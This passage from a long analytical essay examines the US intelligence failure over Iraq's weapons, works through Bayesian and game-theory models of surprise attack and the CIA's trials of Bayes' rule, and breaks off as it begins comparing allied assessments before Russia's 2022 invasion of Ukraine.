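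The Energy Department, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, agreed. They had a strong argument, because in 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors a rocket that used tubes of exactly the same dimensions and material.

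CIA analysts called the rocket explanation a probable cover story. They also stressed that everyone agreed the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, but that did not show Iraq had bought them for one. Iraq had used intermediaries to buy the tubes, and it would have needed them for either purpose, because UN resolutions barred it from importing such tubes even for ordinary weapons. The Energy Department pointed out the ban at the time, but most agencies took the secrecy as a sign of a nuclear purpose.

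The best argument that the tubes were for centrifuges was that Iraq had demanded far more precision than a simple rocket seemed to need. The Iraq Survey Group eventually found that engineers had tightened the specifications because the rockets were inaccurate and the head of Iraq's military industries wanted quick results. The engineers were frightened and hadn't worked out what was wrong. Some evidence still fitted this explanation poorly, because Iraq had also accepted cruder, home-made tubes for the same rockets. An excellent analyst in 2002 could have said that rockets were the likelier use, but could hardly have been certain.

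### Curveball and the uranium from Niger

Nearly everything the agencies thought they knew about mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence controlled him and would not let the Americans question him freely. One American met him once and came away sceptical. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed on its own summaries of German summaries and did not check whether he was reliable.

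Analysts believed Curveball partly because his story fitted what they already thought. Some of the CIA officers who handle reports from human sources had left analysts to validate him by judging whether his story fitted the other evidence. His story therefore seemed reliable because it matched the analysts' theory, and they then treated it as reliable evidence for that theory. When overhead photographs contradicted one of his main claims, analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception. His reports also made the chemical weapons analysts more confident, since a country making one forbidden weapon seemed likely to be making others.

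Serious doubts about Curveball emerged within the CIA after the estimate came out, but they did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the informant's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. An officer told the WMD Commission that he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the officer recalled Tenet replying "yeah, yeah" and saying he was exhausted. Tenet said he did not remember any such warning. The Defense Intelligence Agency already knew that a second informant was a fabricator, but it had not made sure that analysts stopped using his report, and his claims appeared in both the estimate and the speech.

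The uranium reports mattered less to the analysts than to the later public argument. A foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium ore concentrate. The estimate mentioned this but left it out of the key judgments, and the State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Iraq already had at least 500 tons of uranium in storage, which inspectors checked every year. Some months later the agencies concluded that the reporting was based on forged documents and withdrew it.

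As Jervis points out, the State Department's analysts rightly doubted the reports because they thought Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was bound to be caught. They had not read the reports more carefully than anyone else. Elsewhere in the estimate, most analysts also judged reports by their plausibility, and that led them to the wrong answer.

The Energy Department's position was odder, because it rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Jervis suspects that the uranium reports were important to this view, because a technical fault had kept the department from receiving a CIA cable that discredited them. Nobody drafting the estimate seems to have asked how Iraq would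 enrich uranium without the tubes.

### The inspectors who found nothing

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in the autumn of 2002, after four years away. They found nothing at a site supposedly central to the biological programme, and they saw Iraqis using the disputed tubes in rockets. The IAEA again concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’* argues that the inspectors had extraordinary access and were right. They were right, but in early 2003 there was some reason to doubt their findings, because they had only had time to follow up about half of the leads the British had given them.

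The agencies' failure to formally reconsider their judgement is much harder to defend. A British inquiry led by Lord Butler called the lack of interest in the inspectors' results "odd". Analysts could explain an empty site by saying that Iraq had hidden the weapons. In an earlier memo, the CIA had even treated years of fruitless searches as an indication that the biological plants were "well hidden". If finding weapons and failing to find them both support a theory, inspections cannot test it. How far an empty site should have lowered the odds that Iraq had weapons depends on how likely the inspectors were to find weapons that existed, and nobody seems to have worked this out.

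The agencies had also paid little attention to Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's military industries and defected in 1995. He told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons and that the programmes were moribund. The public heard, falsely, that he had said the programmes were continuing. Jervis could not find out who spread this false account, or why the analysts gave so little weight to what Kamel had actually said.

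### Why Iraq looked guilty

Iraq had deceived the inspectors. In 1991 Kamel ordered his staff to hide nuclear equipment and documents, and Iraq admitted to things only when inspectors confronted it with proof. After he defected, the inspectors obtained large numbers of documents, and Iraq became more cooperative. By then its account was close to the truth, but few people believed it.

In *Misreading Intentions*, a January 2006 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA acknowledged that its analysts had not spent enough time on the possibility that Iraq had changed and that what it was saying by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate (quoted in SASS Institute 2012). Analysts had looked for weapons because weapons mattered most to the United States, but a "paranoid dictatorship" had other things to protect, including its security and reputation.

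The Duelfer report, the main report of the Iraq Survey Group headed by Charles Duelfer, describes some of these things. According to Jervis's summary, Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have terrible weapons, but he also wanted to persuade the UN that he had none so that it would lift its sanctions. He never resolved the contradiction. He feared that the Americans would use unlimited inspections to locate and kill him. His scientists could not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him.

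Even Iraq's honest steps could look like concealment. In his UN speech, Powell quoted an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up, and took it as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons from the inspectors. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a Pentagon study of captured Iraqi records found this reading was mistaken. A government clearing out the last traces of an abandoned programme gives much the same orders as one hiding an active one.

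Saddam misjudged the Americans at least as badly. By late 2002 he had convinced himself they would not attack. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, a press account from 2004, adds that he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he assumed the Americans knew he had no weapons, he may have seen less need to prove it.

### Whether the answer would have changed

Jervis thinks that analysts who had made none of these errors would still have concluded that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stock of chemical weapons, and perhaps biological ones, though they should have been far less certain. He says the evidence would have been enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial. He points out that nobody before the war, including its opponents and analysts in the Arab world, described Saddam's motives as we now understand them.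 As far as he can tell, every other intelligence service also believed Iraq had the weapons, even in countries that opposed the invasion.

The WMD Commission is harsher on the analysts than Jervis is, but the two agree on much. The Commission accepts that suspecting Iraq was reasonable, and does not blame analysts for missing what only a few of Saddam's advisers knew. It objects that the suspicion "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. It thinks they could have come much closer to the truth, and blames them for not considering that Saddam had ended his programmes. Jervis agrees that they should have considered this possibility, but doubts that anyone would have found it credible.

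In its July 2004 report, the Senate committee blamed groupthink and layering, the loss of caveats as analysts build one judgment on another. Jervis rejects the charge of groupthink because the term describes small, close-knit groups, and many of these analysts worked alone or in large, changing groups. The charge of layering is more serious. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a source is honest, an 80 per cent chance that an honest source understood what he saw, and an 80 per cent chance that what he saw was a weapon if he understood it. The chance that all three hold is only 51 per cent. If the next analyst treats the result as settled, that analyst's report will omit the 49 per cent chance of error.

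Jervis's conclusion is most convincing on chemical weapons, which Iraq had used in the 1980s and had never fully accounted for. It is less convincing on nuclear and biological weapons. As of December 2000, the agencies had seen no major nuclear steps, and the tubes did more than anything else to change their minds. Jervis thinks the CIA might have ended up near the State Department's position if a different analyst had worked on the tubes. He also thinks that without Curveball, the agencies would have said that Iraq was seeking biological weapons but that they knew little about the programme or whether it had any stocks. So better work could have changed "yes" to "we cannot tell" on the two most frightening claims, which would have been a large change for a government deciding whether to go to war.

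### Pressure on analysts and leaders' use of their work

Many people think the real cause was political, arguing that Bush's officials wanted a war and analysts gave them a reason for it. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure changed any judgment, and every analyst it asked denied that it had. These denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because few people would admit to changing their work under pressure. When a Senate investigator told Richard Kerr, who had led a CIA review, that nobody could find the analysts who had felt pushed, Kerr suggested that they might be "wiser than to come talk to you".

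Jervis at first also suspected that political pressure was to blame, but he changed his mind after comparing cases. The administration pushed hard for evidence that Saddam was working with al Qaeda, and the agencies refused to supply it. The intelligence offices of the State Department and the air force dissented even though they belonged to policy-minded departments. Analysts had formed much of their view of Iraq's weapons under President Clinton, and they reached their mistaken view of the aluminium tubes in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure for war.

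These comparisons are good evidence against crude pressure, but not against subtler pressure. Jervis accepts that the political mood discouraged second thoughts and encouraged certainty. He finds the best evidence of politicisation in the last months before the war, when analysts ignored the inspectors' results. When a colleague questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, one official replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said. Managers may also have moved doubters off the subject. The Commission asserts that they did but gives little detail.

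How leaders used the estimate is a separate question, which the Commission's members wrote that they were "not authorized" to investigate (quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Saddam had sought uranium in Africa. He attributed the claim to the British, who did believe it, and so implied that his own agencies agreed. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, publicised a report that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes. He left out that these were short-range battlefield weapons, a detail that suggested Saddam was worried about being invaded.

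The intelligence agencies were responsible for some of the exaggeration. Three days after the classified estimate, they released a public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified version opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, and the public version dropped "We judge that". Its key judgments also left out the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information.

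Leaders disregarded other parts of the agencies' work that did not suit them. Analysts wrote in the estimate that Iraq was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for now, and was more likely to attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime. In an article discussed in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer, argues that this judgement undercut the case for invasion. The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right* points out that the agencies also accurately assessed what Iraq would be like after Saddam. Kerr's review found that these assessments had "little or no impact on policy deliberations", as the National Security Archive's *White House Ignored CIA Warnings on Iraq* (2005) reports.

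Iraq was an intelligence failure about weapons and a policy failure about the consequences of invading. Jervis doubts that an honest estimate would have stopped the war. If he is right, a better analyst could have given Congress and the public a more accurate account of the evidence, but probably not have changed the president's decision.

### What a better reasoner could have done with the file

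A better reasoner could have corrected the errors of inference without any new information, partly by asking what else Iraq would need if the theory were true. A centrifuge programme needs many components besides tubes, and there was little sign that Iraq was buying them. Mobile plants that made anthrax should have had safety equipment around them, but nobody had reported any. Agencies seldom recorded such absences, and they struggled to retrieve the negative evidence from their files when the Senate committee asked for it.

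Correcting the sourcing errors required checks outside the file, because analysts could not have proved that Curveball was lying by studying his reports alone. But a careful reader with access to the sources' identities could have traced the biological claims back to one man whom the Americans had barely met, and told Powell so. The reader would have needed that access because the CIA described its sources to analysts so vaguely that the analysts often mistook one source for several. Collectors could also have asked more neutral questions. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information on Iraq's weapons programmes, which encouraged informants to supply some. British intelligence had avoided this problem in the Second World War by asking about a new German weapon without revealing what it suspected.

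Saddam's conduct would have misled even a careful reasoner with good sources. Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied about its programmes and obstructed inspectors, and most governments that behave this way are hiding something. A better analyst might have noticed that his behaviour made little sense, since it was likely to get him overthrown whether or not he had weapons. Jervis thinks that noticing this might have led to useful doubts, but it would not have revealed that the scientists were afraid to mention the anthrax.

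## Whether a perfect reasoner would still be surprised

Careful reasoning might still have failed over Iraq, and probability theory can show how general this problem is. An ideal Bayesian analyst would update probabilities on the available evidence without error, never get tired and face no political pressure. This analyst would still miss some attacks and raise many false alarms, and we can estimate how many.

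### Bayes' rule and rare attacks

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 20 per cent equals odds of 1 to 4.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The starting odds come from the base rate, which is how often this kind of event happens.

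In an invented example, Norland attacks Sudmark in 0.5 per cent of months, or about once in 17 years. Sudmark sees Norland mobilise in 80 per cent of the months when an attack comes, and in 5 per cent of other months because of exercises or bluffs. The starting odds of an attack are 1 to 199. Seeing a mobilisation multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 80/5, or 16. The odds are then 16 to 199, a probability of 16/215, or about 7.4 per cent.

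The figure is so low because Norland rarely attacks. Over 1,000 months, it attacks five times, four of them after a visible mobilisation, and it mobilises about 50 times without attacking. That is about 12 false alarms for every true alarm.

More evidence helps, but it helps less when it overlaps with what Sudmark already knows. Suppose Sudmark also looks for a field hospital near the border, which appears in 50 per cent of attack months and 5 per cent of others. Its likelihood ratio is 10 if it is independent of the mobilisation. But armies often set up field hospitals for exercises too. If one appears in 25 per cent of the quiet months in which Norland mobilises, the ratio is only 50/25, or 2, once Sudmark has seen the mobilisation.

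| What Sudmark has seen | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| Mobilisation | 16 to 199 | 7.4% |
| Mobilisation and field hospital, if independent | 160 to 199 | 45% |
| Mobilisation and field hospital, if they overlap | 32 to 199 | 14% |

The CIA analyst Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, thinks overlap of this kind is common as a crisis nears its climax. He imagines a large power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. Its threats and military alerts have by then ruled out harmless intentions, so the only serious alternative to an invasion is heavy pressure that stops short of one. The power would be nearly as likely to move troops if it intended only pressure, so the movements barely change the odds. Stalin was in roughly this position in the spring of 1941, when the arrival of more German divisions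 fitted an ultimatum about as well as an invasion.

### When to raise the alarm

Whether Sudmark should call up its reserves depends on the cost and benefit of an alert as well as the 7.4 per cent probability of attack. Suppose an alert costs C whether or not Norland attacks, and reduces the loss from an attack by L. If the probability of attack is p, the alert saves pL on average. Sudmark should therefore go on alert when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L.

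If an alert costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, the threshold is 5 per cent, and Sudmark should go on alert after every mobilisation. Over 1,000 months it will go on alert about 54 times, and 50 of those will be false alarms. It will also miss the one attack that comes without a visible mobilisation. The policy is still good because the alerts cost 54 and avert losses of 80, but a minister who has just seen ten false alarms in a row will not think so.

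If an alert averts a loss of only 10, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. A mobilisation no longer justifies an alert, so the ideal analyst recommends none, and all five attacks surprise Sudmark. Going on alert at every mobilisation would have cost 54 and averted losses of only 40. After an attack that followed a mobilisation, an inquiry would find that the analysts had seen the mobilisation and recommended no alert, although that was the right recommendation given what they knew.

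Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. The right threshold depends on how much disruption an alert causes and how much harm it can prevent, so the same estimate of 7.4 per cent can justify an alert in one country but not in another. Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, therefore argues that nobody can judge warnings by their accuracy alone, without considering the policy context in which people make and use them. He also doubts that competing agencies would prevent surprises, and thinks they might make matters worse. This could happen in Sudmark if any of three services can raise the alarm, because the most nervous service would in effect set the threshold.

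So far the minister has acted on every warning, but real ministers get tired of false alarms, as Israel's leaders had by October 1973. Cazares, in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes the same reaction among operators of American systems that screen air cargo or detect improvised bombs. When a system keeps raising false alarms, they lose faith in it and ignore it, or even switch it off.

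Roulston and Smith (2004) added this reaction to the standard model of severe-weather warnings and found that the best threshold can then be higher than C/L. Suppose Sudmark's analysts warn before eight attacks out of ten, but they warn so often that the minister acts on only a quarter of their warnings. On average, Sudmark will be ready for two of the ten attacks. If they warn before only four of the ten and the minister acts on three-quarters of their warnings, Sudmark will be ready for three. An analyst who knows that the minister is losing patience may therefore be right to keep quiet about a real danger.

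An alert can also frighten the other side. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether two rational players' fear of each other could make a small initial chance of attack grow, as each takes account of what the other fears. If an alert has a 2 per cent chance of provoking a war that Norland did not intend, and Sudmark would lose 30 in such a war even with its army ready, the threshold for an alert rises from 5 to about 7.8 per cent, which is just high enough to make an alert the wrong response to a mobilisation.

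### What finding nothing in Iraq was worth

The same rule applies to the inspectors' failure to find weapons in Iraq, again with invented numbers. Suppose analysts in late 2002 were 85 per cent sure that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme, and thought the inspectors would miss such a programme 60 per cent of the time. If there were no programme, the inspectors would find nothing 95 per cent of the time and mistake something innocent for evidence the other 5 per cent.

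The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is 60/95, or about 0.63. The odds of 85 to 15 fall to about 3.6 to 1, so the ideal analyst is still about 78 per cent sure that the programme exists. This supports Jervis's view that careful analysts would have reached the wrong conclusion with less confidence.

The result depends heavily on how good the analysts think Iraq is at hiding things. If a hidden programme would escape detection only 20 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists to about 54 per cent. Five fruitless searches with the original odds of escape would lower it to about 36 per cent if the searches were independent. They might not be, because the skill that defeated the first search would probably defeat the next one too.

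If analysts would have taken a discovery by the inspectors as proof, they also have to count finding nothing as at least weak evidence of absence, whatever probabilities they assume. In the original example, a find would have raised the probability to about 98 per cent, so finding nothing has to lower it. The CIA memo that called the biological plants "well hidden" was therefore defensible only if there were separate grounds for believing the plants existed, because fruitless searches could only make their existence less likely.

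### An opponent who reasons too

Norland has so far attacked at a fixed rate, but a real opponent who wants surprise will consider when Sudmark expects an attack. Philosophers call a version of this problem the surprise exam. A teacher promises an unexpected exam next week, and her students reason that it cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday night they would expect it. They then rule out Thursday in the same way, and so on back to Monday, until they seem to have proved that no surprise exam is possible.

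Sober (1998), in *To give a surprise exam, use game theory*, compares the teacher and her students to people playing matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player whose choice is predictable will lose, so each has to choose partly at random. Sober concludes that the teacher should keep some chance of holding the exam even on the last day, which removes the first step of the students' proof.

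Sudmark and Norland can play a similar game. In each period, Sudmark decides whether to go on alert, and Norland decides whether to attack without knowing Sudmark's choice. An alert lowers Sudmark's payoff by 1 but prevents a loss of 20 if Norland attacks. Norland gains G from a surprise attack, loses G if it attacks while Sudmark is on alert, and gets nothing if it doesn't attack.

If Norland always attacked, Sudmark would always be on alert, and Norland would do better to stay at home. But if Norland always stayed at home, Sudmark would stop going on alert, and Norland would want to attack again. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, at rates that leave neither with a better choice:

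- Norland attacks with probability q. Sudmark has no reason to prefer either option when the cost of an alert equals the expected loss it averts, so 1 = 20q and q is 5 per cent.
- Sudmark is on alert with probability a. Norland has no reason to prefer either option when an attack gains nothing on average, so (1 − a)G − aG = 0 and a is 50 per cent.

An attack therefore surprises Sudmark in 2.5% of periods (5% × 50%). Neither side has made a mistake, and neither could do better by changing only its own plan.

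The game also has a result like Handel's paradox. If Norland lost three times as much from attacking during an alert as it gained from a surprise attack, Sudmark would need to be on alert only 25 per cent of the time to remove Norland's temptation to attack. Norland would still attack in 5 per cent of periods, but three-quarters of its attacks would be surprises instead of half.

In this version Sudmark has no intelligence about Norland. If it could see mobilisations as reliably as before, in 80 per cent of attack periods and 5 per cent of others, it could save its alerts for periods when it sees one. Going on alert after 62.5 per cent of visible mobilisations is enough, because Sudmark is then on alert for 0.8 × 0.625, or half, of any attacks. Norland has to attack much less often, about once in 305 periods, because more frequent attacks would make it worthwhile for Sudmark to respond to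 every mobilisation it sees.

Intelligence has reduced surprise attacks from one in every 40 periods to one in every 610, and Sudmark spends about 3 per cent of periods on alert instead of half. But half of all attacks are surprises, as before, so someone who studied only the attacks would conclude that Sudmark's intelligence service had achieved nothing.

Real leaders seldom choose at random, and the exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs. The game is useful mainly because it shows that good intelligence can work by making attacks rarer, even though the attacks that still happen look just as much like failures.

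### Saving a lie for when it matters

An opponent can also choose when to deceive. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, analyses resources that make surprise possible, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon. Using one risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or keep it for a more important occasion. In Axelrod's model, the best rule is to wait until the stakes pass a certain level.

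He illustrates this with dice. His figures correspond to a game in which each roll sets the stakes in dollars. The player can hold back and lose the amount rolled, or use his one chance to win twice that amount and end the game. Using it on the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25, the highest average possible. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the player loses more while waiting than he wins when the six comes up.

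This is a problem for analysts who judge a source by its record. Suppose Norland has announced the end date of 30 exercises and kept to it every time. If Norland would announce an end date whether it planned an exercise or an attack, the likelihood ratio is 1, and its next announcement is no evidence of peace, even with that record. Norland may have been honest those 30 times only because it had too little to gain by lying.

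Axelrod draws the same lesson for leaders, who may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes are highest. He also suggests that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the potential for deception. One reason could be that people rely more on a source they think is good, so an opponent who learns to feed it false evidence can do more damage.

The model assumes that the stakes do not depend on whether anyone uses the deception, and Axelrod notes that waiting for the stakes to reach a fixed level is not always the best rule in more complicated versions. Secrets may be more tempting to use in a long peace, because a spy or a code may be lost before anything important happens. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) later applied a similar model to software flaws known only to the attacker, which can also become useless once used.

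### The CIA's trials of Bayes' rule

From 1967 the CIA tested whether its analysts could use Bayes' rule. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes experiments at the University of Michigan that gave the agency some reason for hope. Students drew poker chips from one of two boxes, without knowing whether theirs had 60 per cent red chips or 40 per cent, with the rest blue. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the mostly red box, and each blue chip cancels one red. Drawing 12 reds and 8 blues leaves four extra reds, so the rule justifies odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, that the box is mostly red. The students became more confident as they drew more chips, but less confident than the rule justified.

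In another experiment, participants read about an invented international crisis and estimated how much more likely each event would be before a war than in peacetime. When their own estimates implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, they typically gave 2 to 1, and when their estimates implied 19 to 1 for peace, they gave about 6 to 1. The Canadian analysts, who were also underconfident, may have made a milder form of this error.

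If Sudmark's analysts treated a mobilisation as though its likelihood ratio were 4 instead of 16, a perfect reasoner would do much better than they would. The analysts would put the chance of attack at 2 per cent, below the 5 per cent threshold for an alert. They would therefore recommend no alert and miss all five attacks in 1,000 months, while a perfect reasoner would catch four of them.

The CIA's first completed test replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. The testers started with January 1962 odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviets sending strategic missiles to Cuba, then adjusted them for each piece of evidence. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow counted slightly against missiles. Reported boasts that Cuba would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases counted slightly in favour, but the testers gave these reports only a 50 per cent chance of being accurate. By mid-September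 the odds against missiles had fallen to 3 to 1, and by the end of the first week of October they were even.

So the CIA chose the more probable answer in its mistaken estimate of September 1962, but a 25 per cent chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba was surely high enough to justify more reconnaissance flights. A statement that the probability had risen from 9 to 25 per cent in nine months might have been more useful to President Kennedy than the estimate he received.

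The replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone in 1967 knew where the missiles had been, and that knowledge could have influenced the likelihood ratios. The result also depended on the starting odds. If they had been 100 to 1 against missiles, the same evidence would have left them at 10 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick expected this problem to be common, since even the huge effort to collect intelligence on Cuba had produced evidence on comparatively few subjects.

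A trial in 1969 used a live crisis, in which some intelligence officers thought the Soviet Union might attack China within a month to destroy its nuclear programme. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports that six senior analysts from different CIA offices started with probabilities of an attack ranging from 20 to 85 per cent. Every week in September they gave a new estimate by intuition. They also listed the week's relevant events and judged how likely each would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. Fisk's team used these judgments to calculate a second estimate by Bayes' rule.

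No attack came, and for five of the six analysts the calculated probability of one was always lower than the intuitive one. This favours the method, but one case cannot show that it is better, because any procedure that produced lower figures would have been more accurate that September, and much less accurate if the Soviets had attacked.

The analyst who began at 85 per cent and those who began at 20 differed in their odds by a factor of about 23. Even if they had agreed on what every later event meant, their final odds would have differed by the same factor. Perfect reasoners can therefore disagree when there is no good base rate from which to set a starting probability.

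Fisk thought the method was most useful for recording why analysts disagreed. One analyst considered the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war. Before the trial, such disagreements had often ended with each analyst accusing the other of overlooking something.

In the mid-1970s the CIA's Office of Political Research issued regular reports based on Bayes' rule. They covered a possible North Vietnamese offensive, a war between China and the Soviet Union, and fighting between Israel and its neighbours. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how analysts submitted items of evidence, a coordinator circulated the combined list, and each analyst, working alone, rated the items. A single item usually changed the result very little. In his example, the Israeli finance minister says that the economy is one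 of "war and scarcity", and an analyst who had put the chance of an Israeli attack at 10 per cent raises it to 12.

Readers liked the reports, and Schweitzer says the calculations moved towards "no war" sooner than the analysts' intuition did. But none of the possible wars that the reports covered broke out while they were being tracked, so the method's correct predictions were all of "no war", and an analyst who wrote that every month would have done as well.

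### Why the method did not spread

Bayes' rule never replaced the CIA's ordinary way of writing estimates, and the agency's own papers suggest several reasons. The method was too slow for a crisis, since the printed reports were at least three days old when they reached their readers, though Schweitzer thought computers might fix that. The method also needed plenty of evidence and a question with clearly separate answers. Some analysts adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted, so Schweitzer stopped putting their names on the calculated lines.

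Proving that the method worked was even harder. Zlotnick pointed out that next week usually looks much like this week, so researchers would need to run many tests to catch a few surprises. They could not test only the issues on which the CIA was about to be surprised, because nobody knows which those are. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) likewise objects to judging later reforms by a few isolated events.

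The trials also revealed mistakes that correct arithmetic doesn't fix. In 1962 Kennedy publicly warned the Soviets against putting missiles in Cuba. He hoped his warnings would deter them, so the warnings should if anything have lowered the estimated odds that missiles were coming. But an analyst who applied the rule mechanically might have raised the odds, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming. Evidence also goes out of date, because a government that was sincere in July can change its mind in August.

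Doubtful sources cause the most trouble. An analyst who thinks the Soviets would never send missiles to Cuba will disbelieve a refugee who claims to have seen one, so the report won't change the analyst's mind. American analysts made the same error in reverse when they trusted Curveball because he confirmed what they already thought. Zlotnick suggested ignoring whether the refugee was telling the truth and asking only how much more likely such stories would be if missiles were on their way.

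### How strong the evidence has to be

A low base rate means that a warning requires stronger evidence, but it does not make surprise unavoidable. With starting odds of 1 to 199, Sudmark needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 10 to reach a 5 per cent threshold, and 199 to reach an even chance. Three independent signs with a ratio of 10 each would raise the probability to 83 per cent. A single item could raise it further. If Sudmark obtains a genuine-looking attack order in 20 per cent of attack months and only 0.01 per cent of others, the ratio is 2,000 and such an order would raise the probability to 91 per cent.

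Such an item is weaker evidence if it is easy to fake. If Norland plants a false attack order in 1 per cent of quiet months, the ratio falls from 2,000 to about 20, and the probability of attack after seeing an order is only about 9 per cent. Likewise, if Norland mobilised as a bluff in half of all quiet months, a mobilisation would have a ratio of 1.6 and leave the chance of attack below 1 per cent.

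Norland would find that expensive, because it would have to keep taking reservists away from their jobs and wearing out its tanks. It can announce an end date without spending anything. A good analyst should therefore give more weight to preparations an opponent would make only if it expected to use them, and should look for evidence from sources the opponent could not all manipulate at once. The Japanese report about Midway's water supply was strong evidence because the Japanese did not know anyone was testing them. American and British analysts also had unusually strong evidence about Russia's plans in late 2021 and early 2022, though others who saw much of the Russian build-up still doubted that Russia would invade.

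## Why services disagreed before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Russian forces invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south early on 24 February 2022. American intelligence officials had described the plan to President Biden four months earlier. French military intelligence did not expect a full-scale invasion until the evening before, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv for talks when it began. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had thought the Russians were probably bluffing. All these governments could see the Russian army gathering, so the months before the invasion allow a direct comparison of how capable services judged the same question.

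### Who judged what

Each government had to judge whether Russia could invade, whether it would, and whether it would win. For *Blinded by Bias*, a Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) study, Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 senior officials at NATO's headquarters and in five member states about what they had believed.

When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021, American officials mostly saw a show of strength. According to *Open-eyed yet Cautious*, the study's chapter on the United States, they thought President Putin wanted a summit with Biden, which he got in June. Most of the soldiers left, but the build-up resumed in September. In October Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and William Burns, the director of the CIA, showed the cabinet evidence of a plan to invade with 175,000 troops. By early January senior officials had concluded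 that Russia would invade, though a month later they were still unsure whether it would attack the whole country or only part.

British officials grew alarmed in autumn 2021 because units from a large Russian exercise, Zapad-21, had stayed in Belarus with their ammunition instead of going home. Estonia's foreign intelligence service wrote in its annual report that Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February 2022 and would then need only a political decision.

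French officials at first thought the Russian force too small and unprepared for a major war. *Diplomacy at All Costs*, the chapter on France, recounts that new American and British intelligence changed this assessment in January. The officials then thought Russia might control Ukraine within days, but still expected Putin to decide that the losses would outweigh the gains. Intelligence from allies persuaded French military intelligence on the evening of 23 February that Russia would invade.

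It is harder to establish what Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, believed. *Caught off guard?* (Michaels, 2024) reports that the BND told a parliamentary committee on 16 February that Russia could attack at any time but that the order had not yet come. Its head, Bruno Kahl, later said that two weeks before the invasion his service had been confident it would happen on a large scale. Yet he reportedly told Burns shortly before the attack that it was not going to happen, and he arrived in Kyiv the evening before the attack.

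Ukrainian commanders expected the main fighting to be in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed forces had fought them since 2014. They thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, because the force looked too small to isolate the city and the ground was bad for an offensive. When the invasion began, the Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians north of Kyiv by twelve to one.

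| | Could Russia invade? | Would it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Increasingly likely from October, near certain by 18 February |
| Britain | Yes | Likely, though some of the prime minister's closest advisers had doubts until late |
| Estonia | Yes, from the second half of February | Likely |
| France | Doubtful until January, then yes | Unlikely until the evening of 23 February |
| Germany | Yes, by 16 February at the latest | Disputed: the BND claims to have expected it, but ministers did not |
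| Ukraine | Not with enough troops to take Kyiv | Unlikely, except in the Donbas |

Almost everyone outside Ukraine who considered the third question expected Russia to win quickly.

Sweijs and colleagues sort 22 NATO members by whether they thought a full-scale invasion was likely and by how they helped Ukraine. Ten thought it likely and twelve did not. Governments near Russia were generally quicker to believe it, but Hungary and Slovakia, which border Ukraine, were among the twelve.

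### Why the same troops meant different things

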